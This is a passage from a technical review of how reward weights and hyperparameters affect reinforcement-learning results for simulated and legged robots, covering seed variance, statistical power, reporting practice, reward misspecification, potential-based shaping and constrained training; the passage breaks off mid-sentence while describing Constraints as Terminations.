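If a training setting acts like a reward weight, the best value of each should depend on the other. Dierkes and colleagues tested this with PPO on LunarLander, a simple simulation in which a probe must land on a pad as quickly as possible. They paired a hyperparameter with a reward weight and trained at every combination of 100 values of each, with ten seeds per combination, for a total of 100,000 training runs per pair. The hyperparameters were the discount factor, the learning rate and the GAE parameter λ, which controls how much PPO's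 advantage estimates rely on observed rewards instead of the critic's predictions. The reward weights were for distance to the pad, velocity and tilt.

In some of the grids, a sharp boundary separates weights that lead to a successful landing from weights that don't, and its position depends on the hyperparameter. Some ranges of weights failed at every hyperparameter value tested. Each point averages ten seeds, so a boundary that runs through many neighbouring points is unlikely to be due to chance. If the grids covered the same range as the later searches, from 0 to 1,000 around a default of 100, the spacing was fairly fine, with neighbouring values near the default about 10% apart. Dierkes and colleagues describe the boundaries from the plots and do not measure their width, so the results do not give a value for the brittleness measure B.

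The best discount factor and the best λ both depended strongly on the distance weight, while the best learning rate hardly depended on any of the weights. This is roughly what one would expect if the discount factor is part of the objective and the learning rate is not. λ is a partial exception because it isn't part of the objective but acts much like a shorter horizon. PPO's advantage estimates weight the critic's prediction error k steps ahead by (γλ)^k. With LunarLander's defaults of 0.999 for γ and 0.98 for λ, that weight fades over about 48 steps, compared with 1,000 for γ alone, and only the critic's predictions account for what happens later. The tilt weight had almost no effect on any of the best hyperparameters, and its own best value was near zero.

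They then searched for good settings automatically on harder tasks. The search algorithm, DEHB, tries many settings in short training runs and gives longer runs to the promising ones. Its budget equalled 133 full training runs for PPO and 80 for SAC. They repeated each search five times and retrained the best settings from each with ten new seeds. The table gives the median results. The Ant and humanoid scores are for distance travelled. In Wipe, a simulated robot arm cleans a table, and the scores are for dirt removed, with a maximum of 142.

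| Task and algorithm | Default settings | Weights searched | Hyperparameters searched | Both searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, PPO | 6,785 | 6,706 | 8,111 | 8,049 |
| Humanoid, PPO | 4,196 | 4,464 | 4,826 | 5,433 |
| Humanoid, SAC | 3,273 | 5,284 | 4,881 | 6,033 |
| Wipe, SAC | 101 | 108 | 132 | 136 |

Searching reward weights and hyperparameters together clearly helped the humanoid. Compared with searching hyperparameters alone, it made little difference on Wipe and none on Ant. The humanoid's gains came with large changes to the reward. The ratio of the distance weight to the weight on staying healthy rose tenfold, from 0.25 by default to 2.5 in the best SAC settings. This is little evidence about brittleness, which concerns small changes in the weights.

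Dierkes and colleagues also ran a version in which DEHB searched only the hyperparameters and each trial drew its reward weights at random. For most weights, the range started at zero and ended at two to ten times the default. This version scored 5,913 for the humanoid with SAC and 134 on Wipe, within 2% of the full search. If only a tiny range of weights worked, random draws would rarely have hit it on such a budget. Good weights for these tasks must therefore be fairly common, at least when the hyperparameters can be tuned to them.

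The best evidence on hyperparameters in general comes from *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (September 2026), which studied offline learning, where a policy learns only from recorded data. The study did not vary reward weights. It compared the spread of results across hyperparameter settings with the spread across seeds for 731 combinations of algorithm and dataset. The spread across hyperparameter settings was larger in 92% of the combinations. Among the best quarter of settings, however, changing the setting affected results about as much as changing the seed.

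The most important setting often differed between tasks. On continuous-control tasks, it was usually the learning rate for two algorithms. For three others, it was a setting that affects the objective: the discount factor, a penalty for departing from the recorded actions, or a threshold in an extra penalty on the value estimates. Defaults built from good settings on other tasks raised the average normalised score on 25 unseen tasks from 0.47 to 0.70, compared with 0.93 after full tuning. Good settings therefore overlap between tasks, but tuning on each new task still helps.

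Settings chosen for one task can also fail completely on another that looks similar. Nolle, Cusack and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Physical Systems*, used PPO to train a simulated car on parking spaces that differed only in their angle. They chose the reward and hyperparameters for perpendicular parking. In five runs, the car learned to park reliably in perpendicular spaces and those at 25 and 50 degrees, but it never learned parallel parking. To solve this, they had to change both the reward and the hyperparameters, including using different learning rates, larger batches and longer training.

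An engineer who changed the two one at a time would have wrongly concluded that neither mattered. Nolle and colleagues do not give figures for the retuned runs or describe the new reward, so readers can't judge how large the changes were. The main experiment also trained one network on the four manoeuvres in sequence, which may have made parallel parking harder. When Nolle and colleagues reversed the order and started with parallel parking, the car learned none of the four.

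### Better training on a misweighted reward

Better training helps only if the reward ranks policies in the right order, which the default reward on Wipe does not do. A robot arm that leaves some dirt but keeps touching the table until time runs out can collect more reward than one that finishes cleaning quickly. When Dierkes and colleagues searched for new reward weights while keeping the default hyperparameters, the amount of dirt removed rose from 101 to 108, but the score under the default reward fell from 108 to 77. An algorithm better at maximising the default reward might therefore have left the table dirtier.

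In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt kept a faulty reward fixed and made the training more powerful. They built nine faulty rewards for four simulated systems: highway traffic, a city's COVID restrictions, the Atari game Riverraid and insulin dosing for a diabetic patient. They trained agents on the faulty reward and evaluated them on the true one. They mainly varied the size of the neural networks, by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

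In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the networks grew. In four of those five, it fell abruptly and the behaviour changed in kind. In one of these cases, the training reward was meant to shorten commutes but measured average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge a car from a slip road into the traffic. Larger ones stopped it on the slip road, which left its passengers stuck but let the more numerous cars on the highway keep up their speed.

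That reward used the wrong measure. The cases relevant to an engineer choosing weights are misweightings, where the reward contains the right terms in the wrong proportions.

| Fault in the reward | Cases | True reward fell with network size | Fell abruptly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right terms, wrong weights | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong measure of the goal | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Right measure, too small an area | 1 | 1 | 1 |

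Of the four misweightings, only the one that penalised lane changes too lightly was harmful. The other three under-penalised acceleration in traffic, the health cost of COVID, and jerky movement in Riverraid. By this count, wrong weights were less dangerous than wrong measures, but four cases of each are too few to support a confident conclusion.

The count may also be too low. When Pan and colleagues trained on the misweighted Riverraid reward for different lengths of time, the true reward first rose and then fell, yet their summary lists the same reward as harmless. The summary appears to cover only network size. If so, the two results are compatible, because a misweighting could be harmless as the network grows but harmful when training runs for longer. The traffic results show a similar discrepancy. In a separate set of policies that Pan and colleagues assembled to test methods of detecting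 bad behaviour, both traffic misweightings produced mostly problematic policies, at least seven for each. One author assigned these labels by comparing the policies with each other, so they are weaker evidence than a measured fall in true reward.

Pan and colleagues also tested finer control of a car's acceleration in the traffic simulation and more accurate infection data in the COVID simulation. The true reward fell in the traffic test and dropped slightly in the COVID test, while the reward used in training stayed about the same in both. The team tested training length, action precision and observation quality in only one system each, so the finding of abrupt changes in four of nine cases applies only to network size.

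None of the four systems is a robot, and the changes in network size were much larger than a 10% change in a weight. Pan and colleagues do not report how many training runs they did at each size, so chance differences between runs could explain some of the abruptness.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically why the true reward can rise and then fall during training. Suppose a robot's motion has a speed x and a smoothness y, and the engineer wants to maximise x + y. The training reward is x + 0.2y, which gives smoothness too little weight. Smoothness can range from −1 to 1, and the motors limit the motion to 2x + y ≤ 2. Training starts with x and y at zero and always moves in the direction that raises the training reward fastest.

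| Stage of training | Speed | Smoothness | Training reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Motor limit reached | 0.91 | 0.18 | 0.95 | 1.09 |
| End | 1.5 | −1 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

Both rewards rise until the robot reaches the motor limit. Beyond that point, each extra unit of speed reduces smoothness by two units, which still raises the training reward but lowers the true reward. With a smoothness weight above 0.5, training moves along the limit in the other direction and ends at a speed of 0.5, a smoothness of 1 and a true reward of 1.5. A small change in the weight around 0.5 therefore makes a large difference to a fully trained robot, but very little to one whose training stops when it reaches the motor limit.

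Karwowski and colleagues measured how often the rise and fall occurs in mazes and other small finite-state problems. They drew pairs of random rewards, treated one of each pair as the true reward, and trained on blends of the two. They varied how hard the training pursued the reward by changing how random the policy was. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of about 30,000 tests. The falls were smaller when a lower discount factor made the agents more short-sighted. Engineers do not choose rewards at random, so the 19.3% is not an estimate for robots.

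They also derive a rule for stopping training early that provably avoids the fall. In the example, each reward points in a direction on a graph of speed against smoothness, and the two directions are 34 degrees apart. A move can reduce the true reward only if it is more than 90 degrees from the true direction. An engineer who does not know the true direction, but is confident that it lies within 34 degrees of the training direction, can therefore safely accept any move within 56 degrees of the training direction. The move along the motor limit is 75 degrees from the training direction, so the engineer stops before making it and keeps a true reward of 1.09 instead of ending with 0.5.

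Stopping early gives up some true reward when the weights are nearly right. With a smoothness weight of 0.6, the two rewards are only 14 degrees apart, but the move along the limit is at 86 degrees and fails the test. So the engineer stops at a true reward of 1.23, although further training would have reached 1.5. To use such a test on a legged robot, the engineer would also need a trustworthy bound on how wrong the weights are and a way to measure these angles for a neural-network policy.

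## Telling a weight effect from chance, and reporting it

An engineer who raises a torque weight by 10%, retrains once and gets a slower robot can't tell whether the higher weight or chance slowed it down. Reusing the same seed doesn't settle this, because the two runs can still diverge after the first update. The engineer has to train several robots at each weight and compare the groups.

### Identical runs that look different

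Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained the simulated cheetah ten times with TRPO, the forerunner of PPO, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and plotted each group's average return. The two curves are so far apart that they look as if they came from different algorithms. A t-test, which compares the gap between two averages with the spread of the runs, gave a p-value of 0.0016 averaged over training. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large when there is no real difference.

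That p-value overstates how unusual the split was. There are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, so a random split produces the most extreme one 0.8% of the time, five times as often as the p-value implies. The example proves that five runs can mislead, but it doesn't measure how often.

*How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) gives a similar case on the same cheetah. It compares two algorithms with the same true performance, using five seeds each, and reports a p-value of 0.031 and a 95% interval of 259 to 1,564 for the difference in return. When there is no true difference, a test at the 5% level gives a false positive one time in twenty, even if all its assumptions hold.

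The largest recent measurement of variation between seeds is in Tanaka and Mahmood's *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They ran PPO and SAC 100 times each on 59 simulated control tasks, changing only the seed. They measured spread as the gap between the 5th and 95th percentile runs, divided by the range of possible scores. On 21 tasks where the algorithms made reasonable progress, this spread averaged 33% for PPO and 25% for SAC at the end of training. On one of the tasks, in which a two-legged walker must stand up, PPO runs that differed only in seed scored from about 200 to 900 out of 1,000.

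Results for legged robots may vary less between seeds than Tanaka and Mahmood's did. They trained in one simulated copy at a time, while robot engineers usually train in thousands, which averages out some of the noise in each update. But the MIT Humanoid's scores still differed between seeds with 4,096 copies.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose runs at the same weight have a standard deviation s, and changing the weight shifts the average by d. The number of runs needed at each weight is about

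n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² (s/d)² ≈ 16 (s/d)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real shift of size d (80% power). *What Broke & Why* (2026) applies this formula to language model training, where it measured a spread of 5 percentage points between seeds. With that spread, confirming a gain of 5 points takes 16 runs per setting, a gain of 3 points takes 44, and a gain of 2 points takes 99.

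The formula assumes s is known. With only a few runs, the researcher also has to estimate s from them, and a t-test allows for that extra uncertainty. The table gives the smallest shift detectable with 80% power for each number of runs, in multiples of the spread.

| Runs at each weight | Spread known | Spread estimated (t-test) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.3 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
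| 20 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Three runs per weight can reveal a collapse but not a modest change in gait. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) found that three to ten runs were usual in the field. They trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then sampled smaller sets of those runs. Confirming a 25% improvement in one algorithm's median score took about 25 runs, and confirming a 10% improvement took about 100.

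The formula also applies to the fine-tuning results for DHAV1. Khandelwal and Gupta give two velocity errors for the stronger tracking weights, and the gap of about 0.05 between them is the only indication of the spread between runs. If that gap is due to chance, s is roughly 0.035, and confirming the 0.019 rise they saw with those weights would take about 55 runs at each setting. Two numbers are a poor basis for estimating a spread, but one run per setting is clearly too few.

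Small weight changes are the hardest to test because the brittleness measure B is calculated by dividing by the relative change in the weight, so a small change magnifies any error in the measured behaviour. Suppose the spread in running speed is 10% of the average, and an engineer compares two weights 10% apart. The 95% interval for B is about ±0.9 with ten runs at each weight and ±2.3 with three. Halving the weight change to 5% doubles both figures, and it takes four times as many runs to bring them back down. This may be one reason why the published sweeps provide much more information about tenfold changes than about 10% ones.

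With few runs, finding no significant difference is weak evidence of stability. For this reason, Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting intervals instead of pass-or-fail significance tests. If three runs at each weight give a B of 0 with an interval of ±2.3, the behaviour could still be changing twice as fast as the weight.

The bootstrap estimates an interval by repeatedly drawing new sets of runs at random from the existing ones, with repeats allowed, and measuring how much the average varies. It works well with about ten runs when they cover many tasks, because it can pool runs across tasks. With three runs, its intervals are too narrow. An engineer with one robot and one task can't pool across tasks, so a t-based interval is safer for small groups of runs.

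Testing many weights raises the risk of a false alarm. If an engineer compares six new weights with the original at the 5% threshold and none has an effect, the chance of at least one false alarm is up to 26%. Colas and colleagues recommend dividing the threshold by the number of comparisons. For six comparisons, this raises the 16 in the formula to 24. Grouping the weights can reduce the number of runs needed. In a sweep of seven weights with ten runs each, the three lowest and the three highest form two groups of 30 runs, and comparing these groups can reveal a shift of 0.7 times the spread. The engineer must choose the groups before looking at the results.

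The other problem is that picking the best run overstates how well its weight works. Suppose the engineer tries seven values of a weight that has no effect, with one run each, and keeps the best. On average, that run will beat the true mean by 1.35 times the spread between runs, so its weight will look well chosen. Retraining at the chosen weight with new seeds, as Dierkes and colleagues did after their automatic searches, gives an unbiased score. Henderson and colleagues found papers that reported only the top few of several runs, which inflates results in the same way.

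Testing one trained policy for a thousand episodes does not help distinguish a weight effect from chance, because it measures that policy precisely but gives no information about what the next training run would produce.

Halving the spread, s, cuts the required number of runs to a quarter. In Tanaka and Mahmood's tests, rescaling the signals inside the neural networks narrowed the spread for PPO on many tasks, but had little effect on SAC's spread or widened it.

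### When runs fall into two behaviours

All these calculations work best when the results form a single bell curve. Tanaka and Mahmood tested this for each of their sets of 100 runs, and only about 32% were compatible with a bell curve. The rest were lopsided or had two peaks.

On one task, swinging a pendulum upright, 30% of PPO runs failed completely, but the usual error band, one standard deviation either side of the average, did not include them. For example, if 30% of runs score 0 and the rest score 1, the average is 0.7 and the standard deviation is 0.46, so the band covers 0.24 to 1.16. It excludes every failure and includes scores above 1, which no run can achieve. When scores form two tight clusters like these, the band excludes the failures whenever they make up less than half of the runs.

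A weight sweep can go wrong in the same way. Suppose an engineer trains 20 robots at each of five energy weights, and every robot either runs at 3 m/s or stands still.

| Energy weight | Robots standing still | Mean speed | Median speed | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 of 20 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 1.1 | 4 of 20 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 1.2 | 8 of 20 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| 1.3 | 12 of 20 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.9 |
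| 1.4 | 16 of 20 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

The mean speed falls gradually as the weight rises, but no individual robot slows down gradually. The median drops suddenly between 1.2 and 1.3, even though the risk of standing still rises by the same amount at every step. The interquartile mean averages only the middle half of the runs, ranked by speed, so it leaves out the first four failures.

Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean for pooling runs across many games, where it keeps a few enormous scores from dominating and needs fewer runs than the median to detect an improvement. But for one robot that may fall over, an engineer most needs to see the lowest quarter of runs, which the interquartile mean discards. Agarwal and colleagues' performance profile, which plots the share of runs that exceed each possible score, is a better fit. In this example, the curve would be flat between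 0 and 3 m/s, where there are no robots.

The most useful single number is the share of runs that show each behaviour. Before the sweep, the engineer needs to write a rule for sorting runs by behaviour metrics. A robot might count as standing still if it covers less than a tenth of the commanded distance, and as trotting if diagonally opposite feet land within 30 milliseconds of each other. The engineer can then report average speed and energy within each group, where averages make sense.

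Comparing the share of robots that trot at different weights takes more runs than engineers might expect. With three runs at each of two weights, the clearest possible result is that all three robots trot at one weight and none at the other. Three trotting robots can be distributed among six runs in 20 ways, and two of those put all three at the same weight, so the p-value is 10%. With four runs at each weight, an equally clear split has a p-value of 3%. Kordos and colleagues had three seeds at each of three penalty weights. If all three robots trotted at a weight of 10 and none of the other six did, the p-value is about 1%, because the test pools the failures at the lower and higher weights.

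Detecting the effect of a weight change takes more runs when only some of the robots switch behaviour. Detecting a rise in the share of robots standing still from 10% to 50% takes about 20 runs at each weight, and a rise from 10% to 30% takes about 62. Even ten runs without a fall are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of up to 26%. Lowering that limit to 5% takes 59 runs without a fall.

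Even a graph of every run's return can fail to show that some runs learned a different behaviour. In one of Henderson and colleagues' test problems, a simulated swimmer can get a return of about 130 by curling up and flailing instead of swimming. The learning curves for these runs looked normal, and the flailing was visible only in the videos.

### Changes in consistency

A change in settings can also make training less reliable without changing the average result. In *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality*, Ouerdane, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) describe test problems whose best possible score is known. For each problem, they first choose a policy and its cost, then construct a system for which that policy is provably the best.

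Yaremenko and colleagues first published an experiment comparing two versions of PPO on 160 unstable control problems. The versions differed only in the optimiser, the routine that turns gradients into parameter changes. One used Adam on 80 problems, and the other used RAdam, a variant of Adam, on the remaining 80. The score was the policy's cost divided by the lowest possible cost. The variance of this score was 2.59 times as high for one optimiser as for the other, with a p-value of 0.000017.

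The standard deviations differ by a factor of 1.6. With 80 problems in each group, a variance ratio of about 1.6 would pass the usual test, whereas groups of ten need a ratio of four.

But the p-value is probably too small, because the test assumes that the scores follow a bell curve and is very sensitive to departures from it. If the scores had tails as heavy as an exponential distribution's, the p-value would be about 0.03. The spread also covers 80 different problems, so it mixes differences in difficulty with differences between seeds. The result is reasonable evidence that the optimiser affected how consistently PPO coped with new problems, but it does not show how much two runs on the same robot would differ.

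If a problem has a known optimum, comparing the robot's return with that optimum would show whether a higher weight changed the best policy or training failed to find it. Such problems are made by constructing a system to fit a chosen solution, so this method can't supply the optimum for an existing robot.

### Scoring sensitivity across tasks

In *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, Adkins, Bowling and White measure how much an algorithm depends on being retuned for each task. They put the scores on a common scale and calculate

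sensitivity = (average score with the best setting for each task) − (average score with the best single setting for all tasks)

Suppose three settings give one robot scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and give another robot 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9. Tuning each robot separately gives an average of 0.9. The best shared setting is the middle one, which averages 0.7, so the sensitivity is the difference, 0.2.

They applied this to PPO on five simulated robots, running each of 625 combinations of four hyperparameters 200 times per robot. They also tested six variants of PPO, for a total of more than 4.3 million runs. All three methods of rescaling the advantages raised both the tuned score and the sensitivity, and for two of them the sensitivity rose by more than the score. Some of the apparent improvement therefore depends on careful tuning for each task.

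An engineer could calculate the same quantity for reward weights by scoring every policy on a fixed behaviour metric. It would measure whether one set of weights can serve several robots, not whether a small error in a weight is harmful. If every robot walked only at torque weights within 5% of the same value, the sensitivity would be zero because one setting would suit them all, yet a 10% error would leave every robot unable to walk.

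The spacing of the settings also matters. Three of the four hyperparameters in this study took values about ten times apart, so the study would have missed a narrow failure region between two values. Adkins and colleagues also excluded combinations that made training diverge in more than 10% of runs and, for the remaining combinations, averaged only the runs that survived. This is sensible for comparing algorithms, but in a weight sweep the failed runs are part of the result.

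They also define a second measure, the smallest number of hyperparameters that must be retuned for each task to reach 95% of the fully tuned score. For some variants of PPO, retuning three of the four hyperparameters gave nearly the fully tuned score. With an equivalent figure for reward weights, an engineer would know how many of a dozen weights need retuning on a new robot.

For a single robot, a plot of the behaviour metric against the weight shows more than either score. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* recommends covering a wide range of values and warns that a poorly chosen range can miss the best value.

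### What another laboratory needs

A laboratory that wants to reproduce a learned gait must first recreate the objective, and a list of weights isn't enough for that.

| What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Formula, weight and units of every reward term | Terms with the same name can reward different things |
| Whether the software multiplies weights by the time step, and which ones | One-off penalties can end up many times too large or too small |
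| Clipping, normalisation and any schedule for the weights | The printed weight may not be the one in force |
| Rules for ending an episode, and how the software treats time-outs | They determine the value of staying up |
| Control rate, discount factor and motor gains | They change the time horizon and the size of penalties |
| Versions of the simulator and training code, terrain, and ranges of randomised physics | Defaults can change between versions |
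| Every seed and the outcome of every run, including falls and crashes | Readers can count the share of each behaviour |
| Rule for choosing which policy to test | The best policy of a run may be far better than the last |
| Weights tried and dropped | They show how wide the working range is |

Two recent reward tables for four-legged robots show why the formulas are necessary. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) and Flores Alvarez and colleagues both reward "feet air time", the time each foot spends off the ground. The first formula subtracts 0.175 seconds from each foot's air time, and the second counts only the time beyond 0.5 seconds. A foot that stays up for 0.3 seconds earns a reward under the first and nothing under the second, whatever the weights.

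Units matter just as much. MiNI-Q's penalty on squared torque has a weight of −10, which is 100,000 times the MIT Humanoid's. The two penalties are equal if the smaller robot, MiNI-Q, uses torques about 316 times lower, for example roughly 0.1 newton-metres where the humanoid uses 30. Someone who copied the weight but measured torque in newton-centimetres would make the penalty 10,000 times too large.

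The time step can cause a similar error. At 50 decisions a second, software that multiplies the weights by the step length divides them all by 50. If a second laboratory's software does this to every weight except the fall penalty, the same printed value makes that penalty 50 times as large relative to the other reward terms.

Using default rewards saves space in a paper, but the paper needs to give their version number. *Morphology-Conditioned World Model for Cross-Embodiment Quadrupedal Locomotion* took each robot's reward terms, weights and ranges of randomised physics from the official Isaac Lab repository. Readers can easily find these settings if they download the same version.

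The training code can matter more than the seed. Henderson and colleagues ran TRPO from three different codebases on the simulated cheetah, with the same hyperparameters and five seeds each, and got average returns of 1,939, 834 and 205. The gap between the highest and lowest is about six times its standard error, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. Researchers can avoid this problem by publishing their code. Seeds alone are not enough, because Agarwal and colleagues point out that graphics processors can give different results from the same seed. They also note that repeating a run exactly does not show whether the result would hold with other seeds, and they urge researchers to release the results of all their runs.

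On hardware too, a single policy that walks counts as one training run, however many kilometres it covers. Hafner and colleagues' robot learned to walk in its only real-world training run, but one success out of one is compatible with a true success rate as low as 5%. To replicate a weight effect on hardware, a laboratory would have to test policies trained from several seeds at each weight.

Discarded reward weights are the most useful item in a report for judging brittleness, and the easiest to leave out. Khandelwal and Gupta are more helpful than most because they list the AI agent's main decisions with the evidence for each, including its decision to back away from penalties that made every episode end with the robot on the ground. They also record a change of terrain that made the simulator freeze less often, without which the later comparisons would have meant little.

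Their headline figure, a roughly 16-fold increase in reward over the early baselines, is harder to use because the agent added weight to the gait term and others along the way. Part of the increase therefore comes from the same behaviour earning more reward. Also reporting the velocity error for the early baselines would show how much the walking itself improved.

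## Reward designs that tolerate wrong weights

Testing one weight properly takes dozens of training runs, and a legged robot's reward can have a dozen weights, so engineers have looked for ways to write the objective that make a wrong weight less harmful. Each design below makes some weights unnecessary or less important, but also adds new numbers to choose.

| Design | Weights it removes or weakens | New numbers |
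|---|---|---|
| Potential-based shaping | Weights on terms that only guide learning | The potential at the end of an episode |
| Constraints | Penalty weights | A limit for each quantity, and settings that enforce it |
| Weights adjusted during training | Balance between task and penalties | A threshold for each penalty |
| Strict priorities | Exchange rate between objectives | An order, a step size and tolerances |
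| Reference motions | Weights that would otherwise decide the gait | The reference and a weight for matching it |

### Shaping rewards that cancel out

Potential-based shaping starts from a score Φ for each state, called the potential, such as how upright the robot is. At each step it adds the change in the score, multiplied by a weight w and with the new score discounted:

w(γΦ(s′) − Φ(s))

Here s is the current state and s′ the next one. Over three steps, the discounted additions come to

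w[(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂)] = w(γ³Φ₃ − Φ₀)

Each potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives the same result for any number of steps, with only the first and last potentials remaining. If γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, the last term approaches zero as the run gets longer. That leaves −wΦ₀, which depends on where the robot starts but not on what it does. Every policy gains or loses the same amount, so the best policy is the same at a weight of 1 as at 1,000.

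Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved this in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. They also proved that, apart from rescaling the whole reward, no other change of this kind is guaranteed to preserve the best policy unless the engineer knows more about the problem. They traced some well-known failures of reward shaping to added rewards that were not potential-based. For example, a robot that earns 1 for every metre it moves towards a door, and loses nothing for moving away, can collect reward for ever by walking back and forth. With a potential-based reward, the robot loses as much by walking away as it gains by walking back. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that single steps around such a loop can still earn a positive shaping reward, but the loop as a whole can't produce a net gain.

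The cancellation fails when an episode ends in a state with a non-zero potential, because no later step subtracts it. Suppose the upright potential is 1 for a standing robot and still 0.4 at the tilt that counts as a fall. Falling then brings a bonus of about 0.4w compared with staying up. At a weight w of 250, this bonus would offset the MIT Humanoid's termination penalty of 100. The standard remedy, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, is to set the potential to zero in every terminal state. However, *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that if the only other reward is for reaching a goal, all failed attempts then have the same return, however close they came. Its method keeps the non-zero potentials and gives up the guarantee.

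A wrong weight can also slow training even when it doesn't change the best policy. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several simple algorithms, shaping has the same effect as using the potential as the initial estimate of future reward. A weight that is far too high then acts like a bad initial estimate, which training has to correct. PPO doesn't start from a table of estimates, so the equivalence is only a guide for robots.

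Jeon and colleagues found that the discount in the shaping formula could make training unstable, although they note that other studies of potential-based shaping do not report changing it. At γ = 0.99, a robot that stays perfectly upright receives −0.01w at every step. A robot that is straightening up also receives a negative reward unless its potential rises by more than about 1% in a hundredth of a second. These losses balance out over the whole future, but a critic that can't yet predict the future well may not account for this, which is probably why they disturb training.

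Jeon and colleagues therefore set γ to 1 in the shaping formula and kept 0.99 for the return. The new term splits into two parts:

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The part in brackets still cancels. The other part is direct shaping at 1% of the weight, so the guarantee no longer holds, but the weight has to be about a hundred times as high to cause the same harm. The highest upright weight in Jeon and colleagues' sweep was 10, which left a direct reward with a weight of 0.1, a fiftieth of the value they had tuned for direct shaping. With γ at 0.97, that remaining weight would be three times as large.

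Potential-based shaping is only suitable for terms that help the robot learn, because it can't express a goal the engineer wants the robot to meet. Jeon and colleagues' body-height term had a target of 0.60 m. Robots trained with direct shaping ran at an average height of 0.596 m, and those trained with the potential-based version at 0.639 m. The second result is a failure if the robot has to fit under a table. The weights on speed, torque and falls still need tuning. Jeon and colleagues also note that the control rate affects the size of potential-based terms. Doubling the rate halves the change in potential at each step, so the term becomes half as large relative to speed tracking.

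### Constraints in place of penalties

A penalty weight sets how much task reward the robot should give up to save a unit of torque. A constraint sets how much torque it may use. The problem becomes

maximise J(π) subject to J_k(π) ≤ d_k for every k

where J is the return of policy π, J_k is the discounted total of cost k, and d_k is its limit. The Lagrangian method turns this back into a weighted sum, but lets training choose the weights. The policy maximises

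J(π) − Σ λ_k (J_k(π) − d_k)

and after each round the software updates each weight λ_k, called a multiplier:

λ_k ← max(0, λ_k + η(J_k(π) − d_k))

The multiplier rises while the robot exceeds the limit and falls when it has room to spare. The step size η determines how fast.

The robot that can run, trot or walk shows both how this works and how it can fail. Running reaches 2 m/s and uses 10 units of energy per step, trotting reaches 1.4 m/s and uses 7, and walking reaches 1 m/s and uses 4. Suppose the limit is 8 units per step, η is 0.01, and training finds the best gait in every round. The multiplier starts at zero, so the robot runs, and each round adds 0.02 because the energy is 2 over the limit. After nine rounds the multiplier is 0.18, which is above the 1/6 at which the best gait switches from running to walking, so the robot walks. Walking is 4 under the limit, so the multiplier drops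 to 0.14, the robot runs for two more rounds, and the pattern repeats.

The average energy is exactly 8, but two out of three policies during training exceed the limit. The trot would always meet the limit and is faster than walking, but training never produces it, because each round maximises a weighted sum and no weight makes the trot best.

Real training responds more slowly than this, but Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, do describe Lagrangian methods as often unstable and sensitive to settings such as the multiplier's starting value. They used a logarithmic barrier instead, which maximises

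J(π) + Σ log(d_k − J_k(π)) / t

The logarithm falls steeply as a cost approaches its limit, and t controls how close to the limit this drop begins. For example, with a limit of 8 and t at 100, the method selects the trot, which scores 1.40 compared with 1.01 for walking. Running has no score because it exceeds the limit.

Kim and colleagues trained six four-legged robots and the humanoid Atlas, with masses from 11 to 135 kg. Their reward had only three terms: speed tracking, torque and smoothness. Eleven constraints covered the other requirements, including joint limits, body contact, foot height, slipping and the timing of the footsteps.

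They also ran a small test of how much the remaining weights matter. Doubling the torque or smoothness weight reduced the corresponding quantity, as intended, and the robot still met every constraint. Either change raised foot clearance from 11 to 13 cm, so the brittleness measure B is about 0.24. The share of mistimed footsteps changed by at most two percentage points. Kim and colleagues do not report how many runs they did at each weight or what doubling a weight does without constraints, so some of this stability may not come from the constraints.

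The other test transferred reward weights between robots. They tuned two training set-ups on the Raibo robot, one with three reward terms and constraints and the other with twelve reward terms and no constraints. They then applied both to ANYmal C, which is twice as heavy, correcting only the torque weight for mass. ANYmal C followed its commands about as well as Raibo when trained with constraints. Without them, it followed commands poorly and moved its hips far from their normal position, because the penalty that had kept Raibo's hips in place was too small on ANYmal C.

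This advantage was less clear in a second version, which used an exponential tracking reward. With constraints, the average command error in that version was 0.367 on Raibo and about 50% higher, at 0.547, on ANYmal C. Even in the main experiments, the torque weight needed a lot of tuning. Before the correction for mass, it was 0.001 for Atlas and 0.03 for the small Mini-cheetah, a thirtyfold range.

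### Constraints that cut off future reward

Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, short for Constraints as Terminations, need only a few extra lines of code in PPO. When the robot breaks a constraint, the software treats the episode as over with probability

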